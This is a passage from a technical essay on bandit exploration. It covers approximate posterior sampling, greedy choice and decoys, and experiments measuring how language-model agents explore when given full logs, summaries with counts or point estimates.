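so the belief can be completely wrong about the choice and still count as a close approximation, provided that the evidence so far happens to favor A.

The theorem assumes an unusual prior, in which A's mean is independent of the difference between the two means. Trials of A then provide no information about which arm is better, so the distance stays constant. Under separate uniform priors the distance changes over time, but it can stay bounded. In one unlucky run, A succeeds once, B fails once, and the agent chooses A from then on. A's posterior converges to 0.4, while B's remains Beta(1, 2), which gives a probability of 0.36 that B's mean is above 0.4. The distance settles at $\ln(1/0.64)$, or about 0.45, so here too the error stays bounded while regret grows linearly.

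The theorem doesn't cover a collapse to a single point if we compare beliefs about the success probabilities themselves, because for $\alpha \le 0$ the divergence between a single point and a continuous posterior is infinite. But the agent's choice depends only on which arm is best, and Phan and colleagues also measure the distance between beliefs about that. By that measure, a point estimate that favors A is the same as the belief with B's region deleted. After the seven trials of the earlier example, with A ahead at 3 successes in 4 against 1 in 3, its distance from the true belief is only $\ln(6/5)$, or about 0.18. We don't need the theorem to see that a full collapse can cause linear regret, since an agent that always chooses A has linear regret whenever B is better. The theorem is useful because it shows that a belief close to the posterior doesn't always lead to choices almost as good.

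Milder overconfidence can also raise regret. Phan and colleagues simulated an agent whose posteriors all had their standard deviations shrunk to 0.3 times the correct value. The arms had means of 0.6 and 0.5 with Gaussian noise, and the prior favored the worse arm, with a mean of 0.9 for it and 0.1 for the better one. Over 100 rounds the agent mostly chose the worse arm, and its average regret over 1,000 runs was higher than with the exact posterior. But a narrowed Gaussian posterior still has some width, so a neglected arm keeps a fixed positive chance of being drawn highest and the agent will eventually return to it, whereas after a full collapse that chance is zero.

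### When forced exploration helps

Phan and colleagues also prove that adding occasional random choices makes the average loss go to zero when the approximation is too narrow ($\alpha \le 0$). This holds for any finite $\epsilon$, under standard conditions on the prior and the rewards. In round $t$ the agent chooses an arm at random with probability $p_t$, and otherwise samples from its approximation. The probability $p_t$ must go to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. A rate of $1/t$ meets both conditions and adds up to only about ten random choices in the first 10,000 rounds.

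The random choices keep producing results from every arm, so the true posterior eventually identifies the best one. For $\alpha \le 0$, the approximation must come to favor the same arm, because its distance from the posterior would become infinite if it kept favoring an arm that the posterior had ruled out. In the simulations, which included a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, forced exploration lowered the regret of the narrow approximations but not that of a deliberately wide one. The narrow approximations also did much better with data collected by exact posterior sampling, which suggests that their main fault was in the data they led the agent to collect.

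For an agent with a summary, the condition on the distance matters most, because random trials help only if their results can change the summary. Suppose the developer makes the agent try a random tool now and then, but the summary keeps the sentence "A works better than B" whatever the extra trials of B show. The agent's belief then drifts ever farther from the true posterior, so the theorem no longer applies, and the regret stays linear.

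Mazumdar and colleagues relate the size of the error to how fast regret grows. In their example, two arms have Gaussian rewards with means 1 and 0. After $n$ trials of the worse arm, the agent draws its estimate of that arm's mean from the true posterior, except that with probability $n^{-\alpha}$ the draw is 2, which nearly always beats the draw for the better arm. (This $\alpha$ is not the one in the divergence.) The regret is then at least of order $T^{1-\alpha}$. A constant error, with $\alpha = 0$, gives linear regret, and an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. For logarithmic regret, the error has to shrink like $1/n$.

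This error makes the agent explore too much, so the example doesn't describe a collapsed belief. A closer case appears in the same work, in the proof that posterior sampling has logarithmic regret. Mazumdar and colleagues need a bound on $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that a draw for the best arm is near or above its true mean. After a few unlucky trials, the posterior mean of the best arm is too low, and only the width of the posterior keeps $p$ from being tiny. They therefore deliberately make every posterior wider than Bayes' rule would. If the belief is a single point that is too low, $p$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

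### An older name for the same trap

In control theory, certainty equivalence means computing the best estimate from the data and then acting as if it were exact. This can lead to incomplete learning, in which the estimate settles on a wrong value because the agent's actions no longer produce data that would correct it. Slivkins and colleagues cite results of this kind from Lai and Robbins (1982) and Keskin and Zeevi (2018) on control problems, and from two other groups on setting prices when demand is unknown.

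Suppose a shop sells $100 - 10p$ units a day at price $p$. The best price is 5, for a daily revenue of 250. The owner doesn't know the formula and believes that the shop sells $120 - 15p$ units. Under that belief, the best price is 4, with expected sales of 60. The true formula also gives 60 at that price, so the owner charges 4, sells 60 units a day on average, and sees no evidence that the belief is wrong. The shop earns an average of 240 a day, 10 less than it could, for as long as the owner charges 4.

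Slivkins and colleagues call such a belief a decoy. It gives the correct average reward for the action the agent takes but wrongly ranks that action as the best. With the two arms from before, a decoy is any belief that puts A at 0.4 and B below 0.4. A recorded conclusion like this can pass every check the agent makes, because the agent only tries A.

### Where greedy choice is good enough

Slivkins and colleagues used decoys to determine when greedy choice works. They assume that the agent knows a finite set of possible reward functions that includes the true one. If the true function has no decoy in the set, the regret of greedy choice grows only logarithmically, whatever data the agent starts with. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each arm, it has a positive probability of getting permanently stuck, so its expected regret grows linearly. As in the two-armed example,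 the lower bound is the number of remaining rounds times the probability of getting stuck times the gap.

An agent faces no decoys if it knows, for instance, that the success probabilities of its two arms add up to 1. If it sees A succeed 40 percent of the time, it can infer that B succeeds 60 percent of the time. Knowing that the best arm succeeds 60 percent of the time would also rule out decoys. But the paper shows that almost any sensible rule has sublinear regret in that situation, provided that it stops choosing an arm once the data have identified the arm as inferior, so greedy choice deserves little credit for succeeding there. For several standard problems in which similar arms have related rewards, the paper finds decoys in almost every case. However, it guarantees only that the probability of getting stuck is positive, and that probability may be extremely small.

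Greedy choice does better when the situation changes from round to round. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees features that affect the rewards, such as the topic of a query, before each choice. If the features vary enough, the arm that looks best also varies, and the agent gathers data on all arms without deliberately exploring. Slivkins and colleagues cite positive results by Kannan and colleagues (2018) and by Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021) for rewards that depend linearly on the features. Adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features can be enough for regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, up to logarithmic factors. This benefit disappears when one arm's reward depends on a feature that no other arm shares, because trying the other arms then provides no information about that feature's effect. It also disappears in most cases when rewards vary smoothly, but not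 necessarily linearly, with the features.

A large number of arms helps for another reason. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study problems with at least $\sqrt{T}$ arms, whose means come from a prior that makes near-perfect arms reasonably common. A greedy agent still abandons good arms after bad luck, but others are nearly as good. When rewards are success or failure, the running average of an arm close enough to perfect has at least a 20 percent chance of never falling below a threshold slightly under the arm's true mean. With many such arms, the agent will very likely find one to stay with. Picking about $\sqrt{T}$ arms at random and then choosing greedily among them gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no rule can achieve a lower order.

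In their simulations with many arms, this version of greedy choice beat posterior sampling, which spent too many trials on arms that were clearly worse. This advantage depends on the number of arms. In an experiment with 8,000 rounds and contexts that varied in only two dimensions, greedy choice had much higher regret with 8 arms than with 300.

The loss also depends on the size of the gap. With one trial per arm and success probabilities at equal distances from 0.5, the loss per round from the unlucky start is $\Delta(1-\Delta)^2/4$. It peaks at 0.037 when the gap is one third, so the example with 0.6 and 0.4 is close to the worst case. At 0.9 and 0.1 the loss is 0.008, because the better arm rarely fails first, and at 0.51 and 0.49 it is 0.005, because the arms are almost equally good. A few more trials also prevent mistakes much more effectively when the gap is large. After ten trials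 of each arm, the chance of judging the wrong arm better is less than one in 20,000 at 0.9 and 0.1, against 13 percent at 0.6 and 0.4. If the better arm never fails, a single trial of each can't make it look worse.

Finally, exploration helps only if enough rounds remain to use what the agent learns. In the last round none remain, so greedy choice is optimal. In the seven-trial example, trying B lowers expected reward by about 0.27, and B would need five successes in a row before its posterior mean exceeded A's. The chance of that is about 5 percent, so with only a handful of rounds left the agent should choose A. In the two-armed example with one trial each, greedy choice falls clearly behind the logarithmic benchmark only after a few hundred rounds.

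### Which of these conditions an agent meets

How much of this defence applies depends on the task, and what follows is a judgement about typical ones. An agent that debugs a program usually gets the same error from the same command, so the gap between what works and what doesn't is large and one trial is enough to tell them apart. Many tasks also end within about a hundred steps, so a premature conclusion does little harm, and a rule that explores a lot may do more. The danger is greater when later sessions reuse the summary, because the horizon is then the whole period in which agents rely on it.

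An agent that writes its own search queries, prompts or programs has a practically unlimited number of options, many of them about equally good, which resembles the setting of Bayati and colleagues. An agent that chooses between three search tools or two suppliers is not in that setting, because it has far fewer options than $\sqrt{T}$, which is already about 14 for a run of 200 steps. Early commitment does the most damage when rewards are noisy, options are few and the choice is used for a long time, and all three can easily be true when an agent chooses a tool or a provider.

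Varied contexts seem to be the most promising protection, but they help only if the agent relates a tool's success to the features of the query. "Tool A works better than tool B" mentions no features, so an agent that follows it chooses A every time, however much the queries vary. A summary that recorded which tool worked for which kind of query would preserve some of the benefit.

The positive results also assume that the agent has more information than a point-estimate summary provides. The greedy agent in the theorems by Slivkins and colleagues fits its estimates to all the data in every round. This requires each arm's average reward and number of trials, because averages based on more trials get more weight. The agent in the results by Bayati and colleagues keeps a running average for each arm and drops an arm whose average falls below another's. An agent that has only the summary lacks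 the full records these calculations require, so it can fail even in tasks where an ordinary greedy agent would succeed.

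## The case that a summary with counts loses nothing that matters

A point-estimate summary leaves out numbers that would take up very little space. If the success probabilities are fixed, a developer who records each arm's average reward and number of trials can delete the log without losing anything, so the argument about lost uncertainty would apply only to badly written summaries.

Compression may even help. A model that reads a list of a hundred results has to sort them by arm and average them before it can compare the arms, and a table saves it this work. In *Failing to Explore*, language models, including GPT-5 models, settled too early on poor solutions and gained little from extra attempts, but periodic summaries of the history consistently improved their exploration.

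### A definition of a sufficient summary

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, define what it means for a summary to preserve enough. They write $\phi$ for any procedure that turns a history into text. $\Pi^{\phi}$ is the set of decision rules that read only this text, $\Pi^{\text{raw}}$ is the set of rules that read the full log, and $\mathrm{REG}(\pi)$ is the expected regret of a rule $\pi$ over $T$ rounds. The text is sufficient if

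$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\left[\inf_{\pi\in\Pi^{\phi}}\frac{1}{T}\mathrm{REG}(\pi)\;-\;\inf_{\pi\in\Pi^{\text{raw}}}\frac{1}{T}\mathrm{REG}(\pi)\right]=0.$$

A text is sufficient if, in the long run, the best rule that uses it has an average loss per round no higher than that of the best rule that uses the log. In a bandit, the average loss of good rules that use the log goes to zero, so a text is sufficient if at least one rule that uses it has sublinear regret.

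A table with counts meets this condition, because posterior sampling needs nothing else. But a text with much less information can meet it too. For example, an agent following an ε-greedy rule can choose an arm at random with probability $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/3}$ in round $t$, and otherwise choose the arm with the highest average. To make this choice, it needs the averages and the round number but no counts. The agent makes about 700 random choices in the first 10,000 rounds and 15,000 in the first million, so their share falls from 7 percent to 1.5 percent. These choices keep sampling every arm, so the averages eventually rank the best arm first. Regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is sublinear, so missing counts alone do not force linear regret.

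This rule uses the averages only to find the highest one, so the round number and the sentence "Tool A has the best average so far" would also be enough, provided that a program rewrites the sentence after every round from a record that includes the counts. If the platform has deleted the log and kept only the averages, nobody can update them exactly without the counts. A designer could avoid this problem by updating an arm's average only after random trials. The schedule fixes roughly how many of those there have been (with two arms, about 75 per arm by round 1,000), so the round number could replace the count. Ordinary agents aren't built this way, so their counts have to be recorded somewhere.

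Dropping the counts also makes exploration less efficient. Under ε-greedy, the agent spends as many random trials on an arm it has ruled out after a thousand results as on one it has barely tried. With counts, it can concentrate on the arms it knows least about. Besides posterior sampling, the standard method is the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus to each arm's average and chooses the arm with the highest total. In the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the bonus is $\sqrt{1/n}$ for an arm with $n$ trials, which is 0.45 after five trials and 0.03 after a thousand. For a fixed number of arms, UCB's regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$.

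The definition doesn't distinguish between the two rates, since the average loss goes to zero in both cases. It also refers only to the best possible rule. Only an experiment can show whether a language model that reads the table will follow a good rule.

### What GPT-4 did with the counts

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran that experiment with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. These models date from 2023, so the results don't describe current systems, but the comparison between prompts is unusually informative. Their main problem had five arms, one with a 0.6 chance of reward and four with a 0.4 chance, and ran for 100 rounds. In each round the model received the rules, the number of rounds and the history so far, then chose an arm.

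The prompts described the arms as either coloured buttons or advertisements, and gave the history as either a log of every result or a table with each arm's average and number of trials. Some included a hint about exploration, which in the button version involved telling the model it was a bandit algorithm. Some let the model reason step by step before answering, and some asked for a probability for each arm instead of a single choice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also compared temperature 0, which removes chance from the model's wording, with temperature 1.

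Total reward is a poor measure of exploration over only 100 rounds. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 got stuck in half of its runs, yet its median reward was higher than that of posterior sampling. In the other runs it happened to find the best arm early and chose it almost every time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure at round $t$ if the agent never chooses the best arm from that round until the end. Over $N$ runs, the frequency is

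$$\mathrm{SuffFailFreq}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{run } i \text{ has no choice of the best arm in rounds } t,\dots,T\right].$$

They report it for $t = T/2$, the second half of each run. A failure in a short run does not prove that the agent would never have returned to the best arm. But when they extended the simplest prompt to 500 rounds, more than 60 percent of 20 runs had suffix failures, and the average reward was far below that of posterior sampling.

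An agent can also fail by trying all arms about equally often forever. To help detect this, the last column of the table shows how often the agent chose its least-used arm, as a percentage of an equal share, so 100 percent would mean that every arm got the same number of trials. A greedy round is one in which the agent chose an arm with the highest average so far. There were ten runs for each GPT-4 prompt and 1,000 for each of the three algorithms.

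| History | Hint | Requested answer | Suffix failures | Greedy rounds | Least-used arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | No | Arm | 50% | 52% | 3% |
| Log | No | Arm (temperature 1) | 40% | 46% | 4% |
| Log | No | Probabilities | 0% | 45% | 41% |
| Log | No | Reasoning, then arm | 50% | 78% | 9% |
| Log | Yes | Arm | 70% | 59% | 5% |
| Counts | No | Arm | 60% | 99% | 7% |
| Counts | Yes | Reasoning, then arm | 30% | 93% | 9% |
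| Counts | Yes | Reasoning, then arm (temperature 1) | 20% | 88% | 19% |
| Counts | Yes | Reasoning, then probabilities | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| Counts | Yes | Reasoning with a reminder, then arm | 0% | 69% | 33% |
| *Posterior sampling* | | | 1% | 62% | 28% |
| *UCB* | | | 2% | 76% | 18% |
| *Greedy choice* | | | 48% | 100% | 5% |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged that only the prompt with counts, a hint and a reminder to reason succeeded. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning if the instruction came only at the start, so they repeated it at the end of the prompt. With the two prompts that requested probabilities, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures by spreading its choices too evenly. In a longer test with the log, it was still doing so after 200 rounds.

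When the only change to the simplest prompt was to replace the log with counts, suffix failures rose from five runs in ten to six, and greedy rounds rose from 52 percent to 99 percent. GPT-4 had all the information that posterior sampling needs, but it almost always chose the option with the highest average, as if the number of trials were not there. An agent can therefore ignore counts that are in its memory.

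GPT-3.5 behaved the same way in 20 runs per prompt. In the button version at temperature 0, four pairs of prompts ask for a single arm and differ only in whether the history is a log or a table. With the log, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 50, 80, 30 and 65 percent of runs. With the table, it had them in 85 percent of runs for all four prompts, and at least 95 percent of rounds were greedy. So the summary made this model do worse. In a separate test, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 50 different histories, each from 30 rounds of UCB. With the table and no reasoning or hint, it chose the arm with the highest average 94 percent of the time and never chose the least-tried arm. UCB itself would have chosen the arm with the highest average 66 percent of the time and the least-tried arm 9 percent of the time.

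Reasoning seems to have made GPT-4 use the counts. With the same table and hint, the reminder lowered greedy rounds from 93 to 69 percent, close to posterior sampling's 62 percent. It also reduced suffix failures from three runs in ten to none.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested whether the table was needed. They kept the hint and the reminder, replaced the table with the log, and ran each version 40 times for 200 rounds. Suffix failures occurred in one run with the table (3 percent) and five with the log (12 percent). They conclude that summarising the history outside the model is important for exploration. But if the form of the history made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of that size in about one comparison in five. The median reward was also somewhat higher with the log. There is good reason to think the table did no harm when GPT-4 reasoned about it, but only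 weak evidence that it helped.

The samples in the main experiment are smaller still. Zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent. Raising the temperature to 1 prevented one failure in ten runs with the simplest prompt and one in ten with the table, the hint and reasoning. We can conclude almost nothing from this. The effect was clearer for GPT-3.5. With the simplest prompt, suffix failures fell from 50 percent to zero, but the share of the least-used arm rose from 16 to 41 percent, so most of the extra exploration was indiscriminate.

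The advertising version had only three GPT-4 runs per prompt. With the table but no hint or reasoning, all three had suffix failures. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report no advertising result for the prompt that succeeded with buttons, so the evidence for its success comes from one setting and one model.

They do cite related evidence from Park, Liu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same five-armed problem. Their prompt used importance weighting, which divides each observed loss by the agent's probability of choosing that arm, so results from rarely chosen arms count for more. Both models succeeded with this weighting, but without it GPT-4 spread its choices more evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. This supports the view that calculations done outside the model can improve exploration, although the benefit need not come from a table of counts.

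### Counts compared with exploration bonuses

Nie and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with 16 bandit problems and 30 runs of each. The problems had 5 or 20 arms, binary or continuous rewards, and small or large differences between arms. They tested two small open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 9B, and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, Flash and the larger Pro.

Each model received its history as a log, as a summary with counts, or as the same summary plus each arm's estimated value and UCB exploration bonus. A model given the third version could reproduce UCB exactly by adding the two numbers for each arm and choosing the arm with the largest sum.

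Nie and colleagues measured performance by win rate. They compared every version of every model with every other on each problem, and counted a win only when one version's reward was higher by a statistically significant margin. Inconclusive comparisons count against both sides, so the average win rate is below 50 percent.

| Model | Log | Summary with counts | Counts and exploration bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
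| Gemma 2B | 7.6% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 10.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The two larger models did better with counts than with the log, and adding bonuses that showed how much each arm was worth exploring brought no overall improvement. This is fairly strong support for the claim that a summary with counts preserves what matters. But even with the bonuses, Gemini Pro's win rate was about 30 points below UCB's 90.6 percent, so missing information can't explain its remaining losses, and the model did not make full use of the information it had.

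Too little exploration is only part of the explanation. Nie and colleagues recorded how Gemini Pro distributed its choices when it had the counts, on problems where the reward was success or failure. After 100 rounds, its least-used arm had received 79 percent of an equal share of the choices, close to the 82 percent under UCB. But after 1,000 rounds, Pro had chosen the best arm only 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for UCB. Pro tried the arms widely early on, then mostly failed to settle on the best one. Flash had barely explored by round 100 and ended up choosing the best arm 10.7 percent of the time, less than the 12.5 percent expected from random choice if problems with 5 and 20 arms have equal weight in the average.

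Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to the regret of each model, with one term that grows like a power of $\log T$ and one that grows in proportion to $T$:

$$f(T)=\frac{\lambda\,(\log T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta}+\beta T+\lambda_2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best arms. A model that eventually learns should have $\beta$ near zero. With counts or bonuses, Gemini Pro came close to this, while the Gemma models had linear regret in nearly every version. On the harder problems, fewer models reached zero. A curve fitted to at most 1,000 rounds can't establish what happens in the long run, but the results agree with the view that a capable model can learn from a table of counts.

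At least one model did better with logs than with a table. When Nie and colleagues trained Gemini Flash to imitate UCB's choices, its win rate was 65.6 percent when it was trained and tested on logs, but only 28.3 percent when it was trained and tested on summaries. They suggest that the full sequence of actions and rewards makes it easier to learn the pattern behind UCB's exploration.

In all of these experiments, a program outside the model calculated the averages and counts from a complete record. The results therefore apply to accurate summaries, and a summary that the model writes itself may well be inaccurate.

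### Newer models can do the arithmetic

Sparing a model some arithmetic is now a much weaker reason to give it a table for simple bandits. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) gave models a raw log for five arms and asked which arm had the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose the wrong one, especially when the log was long or the two best averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time, at every log length and gap they tested. Harris and Slivkins think the older models' mistakes partly explain their failures with raw logs in earlier bandit experiments.

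A current model that has the log can therefore calculate the averages itself, at least in a problem of this size. But the test did not measure exploration, because the model was told to make the greedy choice. The log also listed a reward for every arm in every round, so every arm had the same number of results, and a model that ignored sample size could still get a perfect score.

Results were worse when the best arm depended on the context. In one set of tasks, the model saw a few numbers before each choice, and each arm's expected reward was a linear function of those numbers. With two arms and two numbers, larger GPT-5 models did better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. Linear regression set the upper limit because the rewards were linear.

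Harris and Slivkins tried several ways of shortening the history. One keeps only the $k$ past rounds whose contexts are most similar to the new one. Another sorts all past contexts into $k$ clusters and reports each arm's average reward in each cluster. A third combines the two and reports only the clusters nearest to the new context. On a task with 4,000 rounds, far too many to fit in GPT-4's context window, these methods let GPT-4 choose the best arm about 80 to 90 percent of the time when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it chose the best arm about 60 to 85 percent of the time, so reasoning does not always help a model use a summary.

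The benefit shrank on a larger task with five arms and five numbers per context. GPT-4o did hardly better than guessing when it was given cluster averages. It was right about half the time when given the most similar rounds, and about 60 percent of the time when given both. Regression did much better. On a task with text descriptions and non-linear rewards, regression was right only 70 percent of the time, but it still beat GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, whichever form of history they were given.

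They also used the movie recommendation task of Nie and colleagues, with ratings from 0 to 5. After 200 rounds, GPT-5.2 recommended movies with an average rating of 3.46 when it read the full history and 3.83 when it read the ten most similar rounds. With ten clusters, the average was 2.45. Regression reached 4.06. Shortening the history can make the recommendations much better or much worse, depending on how it is done.

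The cluster summaries are point estimates. Harris and Slivkins gave the model each average as if it were a single past result, without mentioning the clusters or the number of rounds behind it. This omission can't explain the low score for movies, because those ratings contained no noise. The more likely problem there was that each cluster combined users with different tastes. But an agent that has to explore would lack the sample sizes if it were given such a summary. Keeping the most similar rounds avoids this, but only if the complete log still exists, because a program has to search it again for every new context.

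### Too many arms or contexts for a table

Krishnamurthy and colleagues concede that a summary with counts does not extend well to problems with many arms or contexts, because the agent may try each combination only a few times, and a table of averages is then hardly shorter than the log. Suppose an agent chooses among three search tools whose success depends on which of ten topics and four languages a query belongs to. That makes 120 combinations, so after 200 queries the average combination has fewer than two results. The problem is worse for an agent that writes a new search query each time, because it tries each arm only once and the table is the log in another order.

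A compact summary can still exist if the rewards follow a known pattern. In the movie task of Nie and colleagues, five numbers describe each user, and the rating for each movie is a linear function of them. Estimating this function and its uncertainty takes a symmetric five-by-five matrix and a list of five numbers, or 20 distinct numbers per movie. For 30 movies, the summary has 600 numbers however many rounds have passed. Nie and colleagues decided not to test this form because the matrices would be hard for a language model to interpret.

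A program did the regression instead and gave the models an estimated rating and an exploration bonus for each movie. Gemini Pro's win rate rose from 7.1 percent with the log to 64.3 percent, and Flash's from zero to 46.4 percent. UCB's counterpart for linear rewards reached 96.4 percent. The models improved far more than in the simple bandit, but the program was now doing most of the statistical work, and it could do so only because its designers knew that the ratings were linear.

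In ordinary use, no designer knows the pattern in advance, so someone, or the model itself, has to choose which features to count by before it is clear which ones matter. If the agent counts successes by topic when the tools' performance differs by language, its counts will be exact, but no later reader can recover that difference from them.

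## The case that the agent is greedy whatever its memory holds

Sample sizes in a summary help only if the model uses them, and without a prompt to reason, GPT-4 mostly didn't. Language models may therefore explore too little even with a complete record, in which case the summary isn't the cause.

Some agents commit to an option before there is much to summarise. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the models typically settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept it until the end, and in many runs they had settled on the worse one. The UCB algorithm usually found the better agent and still tried the other occasionally.

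GPT-5 also scored lower than a very simple program on one task in *Failing to Explore*. The task was to search a tree in which some branches start with high rewards and level off, while others start low and keep rising. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58 percent of the best possible reward. The program, which picked branches at random but favored promising ones, reached 94 percent.

### Small models with a step-by-step record

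In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) investigated why models explore so little. They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandit problems with up to 20 arms and 50 rounds. The prompt listed past choices and rewards step by step.

With ten arms, the smallest model tried only 40 percent of them on average, and the two larger models tried 65 percent. After about ten rounds, the models hardly tried any new arms. When they didn't write out their reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the arms. Lost sample sizes can't explain this, because the models had no samples from the arms they never tried.

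The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever it had done most often. Schmied and colleagues generated short histories of random choices, then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm in 96 percent of cases, even though another arm had given higher rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in only 14 percent, but it was greedy instead. A favored arm appears many times in a log but may appear only once in a summary, so a summary could reduce this bias.

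The names of the arms also affect how much a model explores. The largest model tried almost 90 percent of ten arms when they were numbered, compared with 65 percent when they were named after colors. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that informative labels make models explore less, which improves performance when the labels match the rewards but severely harms it when they don't. Changing the record of results would not remove this bias.

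### Calculating the right choice and making another

The clearest evidence for the rival diagnosis comes from a test in which the 27-billion model had to write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of every arm and then choose the arm with the highest value. UCB gives an untried arm an infinite value, so it tries every arm at least once. Schmied and colleagues counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right arm, which it did 87 percent of the time. Yet even with a correct calculation, they report, the model chose the best of the arms it had already tried in 58 percent of cases and the right arm in only 21 percent. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for correct calculations and greedy choices are 89 and 64 percent.)

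They call this the knowing-doing gap. In the one response they print, the model calculated values of 1.17 for the blue button, 1.47 for the green one and infinity for the rest, and added that it would explore the rest later. It then stated that green had the highest value and chose it. The model's written reasoning already contained the mistake, so "knowing" overstates what it understood. But a better summary would not have prevented the mistake, because the model had worked out the counts and exploration bonuses itself and still made the greedy choice.

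Training changed this behavior without changing the memory. Schmied and colleagues trained models on their own reasoning and choices using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it earns more reward. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the arms and had lower regret. An extra reward for untried arms during training raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 percent. A model trained to copy UCB's choices had about as little regret as UCB.

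They also compared several ways to increase exploration, one of which added each arm's count and average to the log. The most effective was making the agent try every arm once at the start, which brought the 27-billion-parameter model close to UCB's performance. They take this as evidence that the models choose well given enough information. But 50 rounds are too few to show how much reward the agent loses when one unlucky trial leaves it stuck on a bad arm.

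### Current models choosing experiments

Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five far more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. The models had to find good candidates, such as protein variants or reaction conditions, in seven published datasets of 301 to about 159,000 entries. They proposed 30 to 100 experiments in ten batches, and the prompt contained a table of all earlier results.

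To separate the pursuit of value from the pursuit of information, Akke and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results so far. For each candidate $x$ it gives a predicted value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is large if nobody has tested anything similar. They then looked for the two weights that best describe an agent's choices:

$$P(x) \propto \exp\big(V\mu(x) + U\sigma(x)\big).$$

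A high $V$ means the agent prefers candidates with high predicted values. A positive $U$ means it prefers uncertain candidates, and a negative $U$ means it avoids them.

For the five models with reasoning turned on, $U$ was between −2.9 and −2.6 when the prompt hid the chemistry. When two candidates had the same predicted value but one was more uncertain by one standard unit, the models were 13 to 19 times less likely to choose the more uncertain one. They avoided uncertainty more than any of the statistical rules based on predictions, including greedy choice.

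Prior knowledge accounts for part of this. In one dataset, GPT-5.4 included the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) in 5.6 percent of its selections when it saw the real names and in 48.5 percent when it didn't. When it saw the names, it mostly chose a much better-known ligand. But all the models stayed close to earlier candidates even when the prompt hid the names, so prior knowledge can't be the main cause.

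With reasoning on, the proposals differed from earlier candidates in even fewer components than with reasoning off. In *Failing to Explore*, GPT-5-mini scored lower on all three tasks with reasoning on, though the main comparison used only one instance of each task. Reasoning had helped GPT-4 use a table of counts, but it evidently doesn't reliably increase exploration.

The models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their reasoning texts and usually selected options they had described as exploratory. But when they stated a stronger intention to explore, their proposals were no rarer and no farther from the earlier ones. Akke and colleagues therefore describe a lack of competence rather than a failure to act on knowledge. The models tried to explore but could not tell where the uncertain regions were. A sentence asking them to consider every candidate and how each choice could reduce uncertainty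 made almost no difference.

The models also read too much into new results. Akke and colleagues used another language model to read the reasoning texts and estimate how likely each model thought each option was to be the best. A rational agent can't predict which way its next result will move its beliefs, but when these models rated an option highly, its rating tended to fall in the next round. An agent that overreacts to a few noisy results can become too certain even with the full record in front of it, which is the same error that a point-estimate summary makes more likely.

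### Less history, more exploration

Akke and colleagues next gave the language models a tool that fits a statistical model to all the data and ranks the candidates by a rule such as UCB. The language model chose the rule and made the final selection. On the $U$ scale, the tool closed about half of the gap between the language models and the rules that take uncertainty into account.

When they also removed the table of past results from the prompt, $U$ rose into the range of a Thompson sampler. The tool still learned from every result, but the language model no longer saw the individual results. The model also could no longer filter the tool's candidates in this version, so they tested the two changes separately with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. With the chemistry hidden, removing the table alone raised $U$ by 0.43 to 1.27, while removing the filter alone raised it by only 0.04 to 0.48. At the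 midpoints of the estimates, removing the table made the more uncertain of two equally promising candidates about one-third as likely to be chosen as the other, up from about one-sixth.

Their explanation is "context-stickiness", the model's tendency to choose candidates close to those already in the prompt. If this is right, a log would reduce exploration because it puts the old candidates in the prompt.

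The fit left out the term that would distinguish Thompson sampling from UCB, so a value of $U$ in the range of a Thompson sampler doesn't show that the agent was doing posterior sampling. The extra exploration also didn't measurably improve results. Each run had at most 100 experiments, which may have been too few for exploration to help, and seven datasets are too few to detect a modest benefit.

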